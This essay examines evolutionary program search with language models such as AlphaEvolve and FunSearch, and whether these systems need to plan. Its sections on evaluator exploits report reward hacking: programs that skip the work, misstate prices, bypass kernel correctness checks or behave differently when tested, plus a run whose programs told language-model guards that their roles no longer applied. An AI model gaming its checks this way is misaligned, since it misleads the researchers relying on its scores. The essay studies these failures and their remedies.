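How well a function performs can't be measured exactly, because an organism meets only a limited number of situations. In each generation, the model therefore tests the possible mutations on a random sample of situations. If some do better than the current function by more than a set tolerance, one of them replaces it. If none do, one that performs about equally well is chosen. Selection therefore can't act on an improvement too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

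A class of functions is *evolvable* if this process gets close to the ideal with high probability, whichever function in the class is the ideal and wherever the process starts. The numbers of mutations, test situations and generations must grow at most polynomially with the problem size *n*, for example as *n*² or *n*³ but not as 2ⁿ.

Some simple rules are evolvable when all situations are equally likely. These include rules that require several conditions to hold at once, such as "respond if it is warm and wet". Adding a correct condition or dropping a wrong one can improve performance, so selection can approach the full rule in small steps.

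*Parity* functions are not evolvable, even in that simple setting. For example, suppose a lamp is connected to 100 switches and lights when an odd number of the switches in some secret group are on. A guess at the group that is wrong by one switch predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, and so does a guess that is wrong by fifty. All the wrong guesses score 0, as in the fourth row of the table.

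Yet ordinary algebra can easily identify the group of switches that controls the lamp. Each observation of the switches and the lamp gives an equation, and a little over a hundred are usually enough. A goal can thus be easy for a method that uses individual results but hopeless for one that uses only total scores.

Valiant's limit also applies to clever mutations, because his model allows any efficient procedure to generate them. But the model assumes that all information about the particular target comes from the scores. That assumption doesn't hold for a language model that reads a description of the problem or the results of individual tests, both of which AlphaEvolve's prompts can contain.

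### Partial credit in practice

The makers of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve prefer a score that can rise gradually over one that is only yes or no. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give the example of MAX-SAT, a problem in which one sets true-or-false variables to satisfy as many conditions as possible. The number of satisfied conditions serves as the score, whereas it is unclear how to score half a proof.

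Partial credit does not guarantee a slope, though. An assignment that breaks one condition may have to change almost everywhere before it breaks none.

AlphaEvolve sometimes did poorly without a smooth score. Georgiev and colleagues also found that some scores led it to stable but trivial solutions, and they had to design evaluators to avoid these. This is a mild form of deception, since the score rises as the search moves towards an unwanted solution.

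Smoothness alone doesn't make selection valuable. In both the Heilbronn problem and circle packing, a slight move changes the score slightly. Evolutionary search had its largest lead over independent sampling on the Heilbronn problem, but its lead on circle packing was small.

When a goal doesn't provide a score that registers small improvements, researchers can sometimes design one. For matrix multiplication, they rewarded solvers that reached the lowest rank more often. Georgiev and colleagues also got much better results when one run covered a family of related problems, such as arranging different numbers of points in different dimensions. A program that does well on one size is often a good starting point for the others, so the search can reward progress on easy cases before it makes any on hard ones.

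A search through programs also has more possible targets than a search through constructions. A problem may have only one best construction, but many different programs can produce it.

It is hard to tell in advance which goals can be reached by small scored steps. Georgiev and colleagues suggest running AlphaEvolve on large collections of problems and labelling the ones it fails to solve "AlphaEvolve-hard". The labels would help mathematicians choose what to work on, but assigning them requires trying each problem first. For P4, this means success on one set of goals is weak evidence about another set unless their scores respond to small changes in similar ways.

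### Crossing gaps with informed steps

A search can cross a gap by taking bigger steps, even blind ones. For the five-bit gap, Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017) show in *Fast Genetic Algorithms* that the best setting flips five bits on average instead of one, which cuts the wait from 26 billion trials to about 400 million. But the best setting depends on the width of the gap, which is usually unknown beforehand. They therefore suggest choosing the step size at random in each trial, so that most steps are small but large ones are not too rare. In their experiments with an eight-bit gap, this was at least 2,000 times faster than the standard setting.

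Combining candidates can also help. Two strings may be stuck at the edge of the same gap with different bits wrong, so each can supply correct bits that the other lacks. Doerr and colleagues cite proofs that algorithms that mix strings this way cross such gaps faster. FunSearch similarly shows its language model two programs at a time, so the model can combine them.

Blind steps remain slow because they don't favor the right bits. There are about 75 million ways to choose five bits out of 100, so even a search that always flipped exactly five would need about 75 million trials on average. A proposer that always picked the right five would need one trial, and one that picked them once in a thousand attempts would need about a thousand.

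A language model can make several changes at once when they form a pattern it has learned. The function in Lehman and colleagues' bug-fixing test was itself a parity function, of four bits. If the score were the share of correct outputs, a version that added up the wrong set of bits would be right half the time, however few of its bits were wrong. Random mutation would therefore see no improvement in score until every bit was right. The language model corrected four wrong names about as often as one, so it could get from the broken program to the repaired one in a single step, even though the programs' scores were unchanged.

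Doerr observes that large steps, in which many bits flip at once, mainly help a search escape dead ends and do little to speed up progress on an easy slope. This may be why the best models in Zhang and colleagues' study made frequent small improvements, if the tasks had enough slope for small steps to raise the score.

Prior knowledge also helps only when it is relevant to the goal. A combination lock doesn't show when a number is nearly correct. Someone who knows the owner's birthday may still open it in a few tries, but the birthday is no help if the owner chose the number at random. Similarly, a language model has little advantage over random mutation when the changes still needed have nothing in common with code or mathematics it has seen.

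A system that combines selection with a knowledgeable model can reach goals that selection alone could not, so P4 is more plausible for such systems. But P3 is then false of the step that got them across the gap.

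## When a high score is not the goal

On the bit-string problems, a misleading score could make a search hopelessly slow, but the goal always had the highest score. This is not guaranteed with real evaluators. The person who writes one has a goal in mind, but selection acts only on the scores the code returns, so it favours a useless candidate if that candidate scores higher than any real solution. An *evaluator exploit* is a candidate that scores high without doing what the evaluator's author wanted.

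A record score shows that a system reached a hard goal only if the evaluator measured that goal, and P1 therefore has to be checked case by case. FunSearch's evaluator for cap sets measured the goal, since it used whole-number arithmetic to check for lines. Many evaluators are less strict, and some of the mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* discovered what theirs had left out only when apparent progress turned out to be cheating.

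### Programs that skipped the work

Oved and colleagues compared evolutionary search with independent sampling, using the same number of tokens for each, and re-ran the winning programs to see what they did. The best transaction scheduler had scored five times the baseline, but it had placed only three of the 300 transactions it was supposed to put in an efficient order. The evaluator measured throughput without checking that the schedule was complete. After the audit, AdaEvolve's best score on this task fell from 5.06 to 1.02 times that of independent sampling.

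On Cloudcast, the evaluator calculated the price of a data transfer from network data in the submitted plan instead of from the original network. A program could therefore deliver all the data but misstate the price. EvoX's best program did this, and removing it lowered EvoX's ratio from 1.08 to 1.05.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | a schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
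| Cloudcast | a plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | a plan with a false price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | a server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangles | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The PRISM exploits were the most common but the easiest to remove, because the logs already recorded the share of requests served. The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks checked that answers were valid. The one for the Heilbronn problem, for instance, rejected any answer with a point outside the triangle.

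*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes similar failures. One program was meant to spread the work of a language model's many "experts", or specialised parts, evenly across chips. It achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. Another, written for PRISM, deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error, and carried on without a limit.

### Exploits without a language model

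Programs evolved by random mutation have used tricks that look as cunning as deleting a limit and suppressing the error. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2020) collected examples from many researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move fast, and some grew tall and gained speed by falling over. A program-repair system meant to fix a faulty sorting program evolved one that returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the evaluator then gave every candidate full marks.

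One case looks even more like deception. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that had sped up. The organisms evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and to stop copying themselves there. This required no knowledge of Ofria or the purpose of the test, because mutants that happened not to copy themselves during it survived and passed the behaviour on to their descendants.

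The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly says that when an AI model's solution to a test violates the evaluator's intent, this matters for whether the measurement is valid, whatever the model intended. These cases also bear on C2, because a system that can't plan can still produce results its users neither wanted nor expected, so weak planning alone doesn't rule out such results.

### Loose checks in mathematics

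Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve and consider the choice of evaluator, which they call a verifier, critical. Computers often check a condition at many points instead of everywhere, and treat nearly equal numbers as equal. Each approximation can let a candidate pass the check without meeting the condition.

The first problem the team tried involved areas under curves, which the evaluator estimated numerically. If an evaluator samples a curve only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, it will estimate zero area for a function that is zero at those points and large between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and scored impossibly high. The team would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, so that the evaluator doesn't miss anything between the sample points.

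Another problem is to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. In the blog post *math discovery at scale*, Tao recalls that the original evaluator accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place, so the distances were indistinguishable. The researchers then divided the error by the square of the shortest side, which made bunching the corners a bad strategy. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

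A search can still succeed under a stricter evaluator. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. A candidate lists the sofa's positions at a series of moments, so an evaluator that checked only those positions could miss the sofa cutting through a wall between them. AlphaEvolve's evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. The search still came within 0.02% of the largest possible area, and in a three-dimensional version it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier design.

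Some exploits target the programming language instead of the mathematics. A participant in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that a program had created a new type of list and redefined its length. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but an evaluator that calls `len()` on a Python object runs the object's own code.

### Sakana AI's kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to speed up kernels for Nvidia chips. Sakana claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code, but outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit. The exploit let some kernels avoid the correctness check, which the newsletter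 Import AI (2025) compared to the system marking its own homework.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a weakness of this kind in KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing tasks. KernelBench runs a correct reference kernel before the candidate, so the candidate can return the reference kernel's results instead of computing its own.

Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), shows kernels with false speedups of 50 to 120 times and proposes a stricter test. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), excluding the contaminated tasks lowers the average speedup on a set of 200 tasks from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. The remaining 49% gain is still useful, but it is less than a quarter of the 213% the faulty tests had shown.

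### Why rare exploits turn up

Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit. Someone who reads a few dozen programs will probably never see one. But the chance that *N* independent draws contain at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ,

which is about 1% for 100 draws, 63% for 10,000 and over 99.99% for 100,000. A search that keeps only its highest score needs just one exploit to go wrong, provided that the exploit outscores the honest programs.

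The same arithmetic applies to whole runs. The transaction exploit was the winning solution in only three of Oved and colleagues' 120 runs, or one in 40. At that rate, if a researcher makes 40 runs and reports the best, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the 40 ended in the exploit.

Under independent sampling, an exploit stays rare because finding one doesn't change the next draw. In evolutionary search, the program that uses it becomes a parent, and its descendants can inherit the exploit. In the worst of the transaction-scheduling runs, the top 69 programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates got the same score. An auditor who removes the winner from a set of independent samples will probably find a legitimate program in second place, but in that run the auditor would have had to remove 69 programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery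 with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that once an inflated score dominates the choice of parents, the rest of the search is effectively meaningless.

Selection can also build an exploit in stages, because partial credit helps a search reach any high-scoring candidate, including an unwanted one. If leaving out one transaction raises the score a little and leaving out two raises it more, a hill climber can reach a nearly empty schedule that no single edit would have produced.

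### Doing well only on the tests

A program can also do the tested work properly and fail on other cases. This is *overfitting*, and selection makes it more likely even when the tests have no loophole. If 100 equally good programs have test scores that vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer will land about 25 points above its true level on average. With 10,000 programs, the excess is almost 40 points.

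Pelleriti and colleagues looked for overfitting in their EvoTrace runs on programming-contest problems. The searches had used public tests, so for 30 pairings of a run and a problem, the researchers re-scored the successive best programs on the private tests that the contest site AtCoder uses for judging. Two of the four evolutionary systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. Each system was tested on too few problems to rank the four.

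AlphaEvolve overfitted to its evaluator on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, about covering a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible under certain rules. The prompt specified a method that worked for every grid size, but the evaluator tested only sizes that were perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the optimum for all perfect squares, but one of its programs performed erratically on the sizes in between. Selection did not correct this because the evaluator never scored those sizes.

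### Remedies and their limits

Exact arithmetic removes exploits that depend on rounding. Where it isn't practical, *interval arithmetic* calculates a range that is certain to contain the true value, and the evaluator can base the score on the least favourable end. But neither method would have caught the three-transaction schedule, because its numbers were accurate and the evaluator did not check for the other 297 transactions.

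A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, which no set of tests can do. AlphaProof completed one for the three-dimensional Kakeya construction, but the four-dimensional proof was too difficult for it in 2025, so the researchers checked that proof by hand. Better provers can remove that limit, but they can't ensure that the statement they prove includes everything its author wanted.

Held-out tests catch programs that fit particular cases, but not faults in the scoring rule. A scheduler that drops 297 transactions could score just as well on a new workload. Held-out tests also lose their value if researchers keep using them to choose between programs, because luck on those tests then affects the choice.

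Oved and colleagues limited the work of re-running programs with extra checks by re-running a candidate only if its score would beat the best legitimate program so far, which meant about six programs per run instead of 200. These re-runs exposed the incomplete schedules. But re-running the Cloudcast programs reproduced the false prices, which only a comparison with the original network revealed. Seven of the 120 winning Cloudcast programs could not be re-run.

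People can also limit what the language model may change. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could edit only marked sections. The markers work only if the software enforces them, and *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) found that OpenEvolve doesn't enforce them for search-and-replace edits. That project evolved rules for what a language model should discard from its working memory to stay within a size limit. The evaluator didn't check how many items a program had kept, so the researchers added that check. In one run, they also had to reject the leading program, from iteration 1,264, as an exploit and report the one from iteration 1,073 instead.

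Another remedy is to have a second AI agent check each candidate for exploits. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes Vesper, a system that does this and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. AlphaEvolve's interface has a critic that checks the set-up for known weaknesses before a run, but its users still often encountered exploits. A language model that judges candidates also becomes part of the evaluator, so the search may find programs that fool it.

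### Would a proposer with more foresight avoid exploits?

A search did fool language models in a logic puzzle that Georgiev and colleagues invented. Each candidate program could put two questions to three guards, who were played by cheap language models and followed different rules about telling the truth. The program then had to choose a door, and the best prize was $110. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee the prize, but the guards often made mistakes, so the evaluator gave this perfect solution an average score of only $83.

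In its notes, the model correctly identified the guards as the problem. Simpler wording helped a little. The model then proposed attacking the simulation instead of playing by the puzzle's rules, and later programs told the guards that their roles no longer applied and that they had to tell the truth. The average rose to $110.

In this case, the exploit occurred despite information about what the puzzle's authors intended, and information about how the evaluator worked helped produce it. A proposer that can predict what an author wants may also be able to predict where the author's check falls short. Which prediction shapes the proposal depends on what the model has learned to aim for from training and the prompt.

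Comparisons between models don't settle the matter. Oved and colleagues found the transaction exploit in three of 120 winning programs with gpt-5-mini and in none of 118 with gemini-2.5-flash. If the two models were equally prone to it, all three cases would still come from gpt-5-mini about one time in eight. And gemini-2.5-flash produced three winning Cloudcast programs with false prices. A better test would vary how well the proposer can infer the author's intention, keep everything else the same, and count exploits before selection multiplies them.

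Even a strong tendency to avoid exploits might not be enough in a long search. If a model avoided 99% of the exploits it would otherwise write, the rate in the earlier example would fall from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The chance of getting at least one exploit in 10,000 draws would drop from 63% to 1%, but it would be 63% again over a million draws, about as many as FunSearch used. The remaining exploits would also tend to be those the model had failed to recognise, and people might find them harder to spot too.

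## Lookahead and reasoning on the same kinds of problem

Even if a system can reach hard goals without foresight (C1), foresight may still help. Matrix multiplication is a useful test because Google DeepMind worked on it twice, first with a system that looked ahead and then with AlphaEvolve.

### AlphaTensor's game

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turns the search for a matrix multiplication method into a single-player game. The game starts with the tensor for a given matrix size, which is the table of numbers that a method has to reproduce. In each move, the player chooses the weights of one product, and the game subtracts that product's contribution from the table. The player wins when every number is zero. Each move adds one multiplication to the method, so the aim is to win in as few moves as possible.

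Strassen's method for two-by-two matrices shows why the game calls for lookahead. The starting table contains eight 1s, and the ordinary method removes them one at a time. Strassen's product *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) is used in two entries of the answer. Subtracting it clears one of the 1s but turns three zeros into non-zero numbers, so the count of non-zero numbers rises from eight to ten. Whichever of Strassen's seven products comes first, the count rises to at least ten. A hill climber that judged each move by how many non-zero numbers were left would never make any of these first moves, although the seven products together win the game in seven moves.

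AlphaTensor, the system that played the game, chose its moves with a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search. Given a table, the network suggested likely moves and estimated how many more the player would need. Before each real move, the search tried sequences of suggested moves on simulated tables, used the network to estimate how many moves would remain after each sequence, and used those estimates to score the sequence's first move. The rules of the game are exact, so the simulated tables were always right, and only the network's estimates could mislead the search.

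The network learned from its own finished games and from artificial ones. The researchers could generate as many solved examples as they liked by adding up random products to make a table, which is easier than finding the products behind a given table. Training on both kinds of game worked much better than training on either alone. The network's suggestions were essential because most interesting sizes allow more than a trillion possible moves per turn, compared with hundreds in chess or Go.

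AlphaTensor found the 47-multiplication method for four-by-four matrices in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications used to multiply a four-by-five matrix by a five-by-five one from 80 to 76. It also found more than 14,000 essentially different 49-multiplication methods for four-by-four matrices. Before that, people had known only Strassen's nested method.

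AlphaEvolve had no trained player and no tree search over products. Yet Novikov and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best known method for every size up to five, including AlphaTensor's 76, and found the 48-multiplication method for complex matrices. It could do without lookahead partly because its solvers adjusted all the products at once. That version of the problem has no first move that makes the table look worse, and the error can fall gradually from the start. Whether a goal requires lookahead therefore depends partly on how people represent the problem.

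The comparison doesn't show that evolution is the better method. AlphaTensor chose its weights from a short list, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, so it couldn't find a method with complex weights however far ahead it searched. But in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, weights can't change by small amounts, so an ordinary gradient-based solver has no gradient to follow. AlphaEvolve also drew on a language model's extensive knowledge of solvers, and for some matrix sizes the researchers put their own ideas into the starting program.

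### Evolutionary search with a planner

A fairer test would keep the problem, the language model and the budget fixed, and change only whether the system plans. Several recent systems add a component that sounds like a planner, but some of these components don't look ahead.

*EvolVE* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to write Verilog, a language for designing chips. Each point in its tree is a complete program. The system picks one, has a language model improve it, runs the result, and passes the new score up to all the program's ancestors. AlphaTensor's tree contained moves it had not yet made, whereas EvolVE has already run every program in its tree. The tree is a more careful form of selection that helps EvolVE return to families of programs that have done well. The tree search in the *CodeEvolve* that Borra and colleagues built for business software may likewise do less planning than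 its name suggests.

*MLEvolve* (2026) adds links between the branches of such a tree, so that a new program can borrow from several branches, and separates planning from coding. With an ordinary tree instead, it earned medals in 68.18% of machine-learning competitions, down from 81.82%. Those percentages match 15 and 18 out of 22, and a difference of three competitions could easily be due to luck. Both versions had the planner, so the comparison mainly tests the links.

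*K-Search* (2026), which writes kernels, comes closer to real lookahead. Its language model keeps a tree of changes it has not yet tried, each scored by how promising it looks. The system writes implementations of the most promising change until they stop improving. The model then adds new ideas to the tree, revises the scores and removes ideas that now look poor. Evolutionary search can lose a good idea because the first program to use it was badly written, whereas K-Search can keep the idea and try another implementation.

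*The Little Scientist* (2026) tested written plans more directly by comparing several versions of an evolutionary system. In one, each island kept a record of its hypotheses, plans and obstacles. Another had only text about how to approach research, and a third had both the record and the text. The best program from every version scored between 0.857 and 0.877 on held-out data, as did the best program from each of the other kinds of system tested. Plans may still have helped some versions reach these scores sooner. If the task doesn't allow scores much above 0.877, no planner could have shown a large gain in score.

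Work on making AI software run faster provides related evidence. *Arbor* (2026) cites a planning system called PROMPTS that improved production workloads by up to 434%, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of planning from the effect of doing any search. The paper also cites a benchmark, InferenceBench, on which agents were held back by unsystematic testing and too little variety in what they tried, rather than by a lack of knowledge.

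An agent that stays with a program for the whole search has a better chance of planning over many edits. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), each island has one agent that remembers the whole run and can write a separate analysis program and run experiments before it submits a candidate. These experiments are still trials, but they can show why a program fails as well as how badly, which is all a score measures. AgentDiscover gives its agent similar freedom, but its lead over EvoX on the simulated processor is based on one run of each system.

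Planning also uses tokens that a simpler system could use to generate more candidates. The clearest saving so far comes from Zheng and colleagues' agent, which used only one-step prediction to choose which candidates to run. The case for adding tree search or written plans to an evolutionary loop is much weaker.

### Models that reason to a proof

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. It can try an approach, reach a contradiction and start again before anyone scores its answer.

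*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved. Most models solved fewer than 10%, but GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced three new results.

Many of the problems require an exact formula for a number that people can only approximate. The model gets at most five digits of the number, and the checker compares up to 20. A wrong formula that fit the first five digits would have about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of matching the other 15. These problems suit evolutionary search badly because a formula that is one symbol away from the right one can give a completely different value, so a better score doesn't mean the formula is closer to the right one. Wang and colleagues also left out problems that standard numerical searches can solve. Their results therefore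 show what reasoning can do where improving a score in small steps helps little, but they aren't a fair comparison of reasoning and evolutionary search.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had mostly received a single prompt per problem. The model tried about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on 372 of them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). With a single prompt, no archive passes scored candidates from one request to the next, so any intermediate results had to build up within the model's own reasoning.

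In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent is the smallest power *ω* for which some method multiplies *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^*ω* operations when *n* is large. A four-by-four method with *R* multiplications, applied recursively, gives an exponent of log₄ *R*, which is about 2.792 for AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method. Since no method can have an exponent below 9/4, *R* must be at least 4^(9/4), or about 22.6, so every four-by-four method that works on blocks needs at least 23 multiplications, including methods nobody has written down.

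AlphaEvolve could not have established this by scoring any number of methods, because finding a better method would only have lowered the record, and failing to find one would not have shown that none existed. The theorem doesn't provide a four-by-four method with 47 multiplications. Anyone who wanted one would still have to construct it, and evolutionary search might be a good way to try.

Some algorithms also need a proof before anyone can know how good they are. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) cites papers by OpenAI and Anthropic that overturn the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the worst cases of 3-SAT always take exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. An evaluator could time a new algorithm on a million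 examples and still miss the worst one, or a slowdown that begins only at larger sizes.

Reasoning models also find single constructions. Wang and colleagues list a counterexample that Claude Fable 5 found to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. A computer can easily check a proposed counterexample, so an evolutionary system could in principle have searched for one, but it is not obvious how to score a map that almost works.

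### Quantum programs with proofs

In November 2026, Google DeepMind combined reasoning, formal proof and something close to evolution. AlphaEvolve had already produced quantum circuits that Google's Willow processor could run, with a tenth of the error of earlier circuits (Google DeepMind, 2026). Shirobokov and colleagues wanted programs for future machines with hundreds or thousands of reliable qubits, the units in which quantum computers store information. No present computer can run such programs or simulate them in general, so an ordinary evaluator could not measure their performance.

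People wrote each problem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Teams of Gemini 4 agents then had to supply a program, a bound on the resources it would use, and proofs that both were correct. For most problems, the bound applied to the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive operations on error-corrected quantum computers.

| Problem | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
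|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the arcsine function | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| Energy absorbed by fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| A light-driven chemical reaction | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

Shirobokov and colleagues contrast their method with systems like AlphaEvolve that run a single search loop. They fixed the problem and the checker and let each researcher decide how a team should work. Much of what happened still fits the definition of evolutionary search. A shared wiki stored the best verified program for each problem, and new teams could start from it. On the chemical reaction, the record passed from one team to another eight times, and the final program combined techniques from three teams.

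However, reasoning and tests guided the proposals. Agents derived formulas, ran numerical tests, and discussed unproved ideas at scheduled conferences. One team proved that a tempting shortcut could not work, and its note on the wiki stopped two proposals from other teams. An evolutionary algorithm would have ruled out the shortcut only by trying it.

Averaged over the three simulations in the table, 24% of the cost reduction came from ideas that spread through the conferences. The largest single cost reduction for the chemical reaction, 34%, began as one team's proposal, which a second team refined and proved. Such ideas had no verified score when other teams took them up, so selection by score could not have spread them. These shares come from tracing where ideas originated, not from comparing runs with and without conferences, so nobody knows how much the conferences improved the results.

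The fusion program also includes a change that a hill climber would struggle to find. The agents moved the simulated electrons onto a grid in ordinary space, where their interactions take less computation. Moving them there and back adds operations, which bring no benefit until the program also calculates the interactions in the new way. An informed proposer can make both changes together. In the finished program, each step needed 1.42 times as many T gates, but the number of steps fell by a factor of 12.8.

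On the arcsine problem, by contrast, fast testing produced nearly all of the improvement. The agents first considered only a restricted kind of circuit that an ordinary computer can check in seconds, an option the other problems did not offer. This restricted search reduced the cost by a factor of about 260. Formal proof then let the agents use other circuits, which lowered the cost by a further 11%.

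### Is reasoning hidden trial and error?

A defender of blind search could count these results as evidence too. A reasoning model's working often reads like a list of attempts, most of them abandoned. Training also produced this ability by a kind of selection, since it made habits that led to correct answers more likely. On this view, a proof found from a single prompt comes from unseen variation and selection, during both training and reasoning, and supports C1 as much as the cap set result does.

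The point about training is true but proves little, for the reason Kronfeldner gave against Campbell's appeal to earlier trials. AlphaTensor also learned from games it had played, but it still looked ahead before each move.

The attempts a model abandons while reasoning are like a chess engine's lookahead, which also consists of trials, made on an internal board. If the model works out in its text that an approach will fail, and so never submits it, that is foresight, even if the approach first occurred to it at random. Reasoning can therefore be correctly described as trial and error, but that does not save P3.

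Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and the model gets each one right nine times in ten. If it never detects a mistake, it will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If it detects each wrong step immediately and tries again, it will need about 111 steps in total. Trial and error inside the text can therefore be very effective, but only if the model can tell a good step from a bad one. AlphaEvolve uses a separate evaluator to judge candidates, while a reasoning model has to do most of the judging itself, using what it has learned about mathematics.

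It is still disputed whether the attempts inform each other and whether a plan guides them. A model can write a plausible plan that has no effect on what it does next, so reading the text can't settle either question, but experiments that change the text could.

One experiment would be to delete the failed attempts from a half-finished chain of reasoning and let the model continue. If the attempts were independent guesses, the model would lose only a record of what not to repeat. If it had used each failure to narrow down the remaining possibilities, it should do clearly worse. A related test would be to compare one long chain of reasoning with many short ones that use the same total number of tokens, with a checker to pick out any correct answer. If the model is making independent guesses, both approaches should succeed about equally often.

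Neither test would distinguish planning from evolution within the text, because evolution also builds on earlier attempts. Researchers could test for planning by replacing the model's stated plan with a different one that looks equally good. If the later steps change to fit the new plan, including steps that are useless until much later in the proof, then the plan is guiding the work. Otherwise, the plan probably only described the work.

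The lamp with 100 switches suggests another test. A model would have almost no chance of guessing the right group of switches, even in a very long text, so if it found the group from the observations without running code, it must have combined those observations by deduction. Any good model has probably seen the algebra for this problem, so the test would need a new problem that also can't be solved by guessing, and where the model can't just apply a method it has learned.

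## From writing programs to acting in the world

Some researchers believe that language models can't plan, and give this as a reason to fear them less. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, argued in a debate in late 2025 that language models pose no existential threat at present because they can't truly plan, The Decoder reports. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, described the opposing fear in a university statement as the fear that larger models "might acquire hazardous abilities including reasoning and planning". In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Tayyar Madabushi (2025) attributes the models' surprising abilities to memory, fluency and learning from examples in the prompt. He argues that models need clear instructions for all but the simplest tasks, and that there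 is no evidence that they threaten humanity.

If C2 is true, this argument is much weaker, because poor planning doesn't by itself put hard goals out of reach. (LeCun also has a reason that C2 doesn't touch. In a 2024 interview with TIME, he said that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate.)

The same premise can also lead to the opposite worry. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, call acting without the ability to plan "a recipe for unpleasant consequences". LeCun similarly said in April 2026 that almost no AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions and that this "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The two views are compatible, because an agent that can't see ahead may be unlikely to carry out a long scheme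 but still quite likely to do harm by mistake, for example by deleting the wrong database.

### A poor planner with a good checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, holds that language models can't plan alone but can be very useful in a loop with an outside checker. Much of the evidence comes from Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks into a required arrangement. GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 puzzles. When the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and moves without changing the rules, it solved at most 4%. The disguise doesn't affect an ordinary planning program, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the model was probably retrieving something like a remembered plan.

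GPT-4 was also bad at checking answers. Asking it to criticise its own answers to a graph-colouring problem made the results worse, because it failed to recognise the correct ones.

The researchers then had a separate program, VAL, check each Blocks World plan against a formal model of the moves. If the plan failed, the language model received feedback and tried again. The success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds. On the disguised version it reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan. On the original version, 15 attempts would have solved more than 99% of the puzzles if each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance on every puzzle. The actual rate was lower, so some puzzles must have been much harder for the model than others, or it kept repeating its mistakes.

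Kambhampati and colleagues see FunSearch as work in the same spirit. Their result exposes a gap in the argument from inability to plan, since a limit on the model need not limit the system that contains it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun similarly says that a "pure" language model does no search, but that systems which generate many candidates and pick the best do a primitive form of it.

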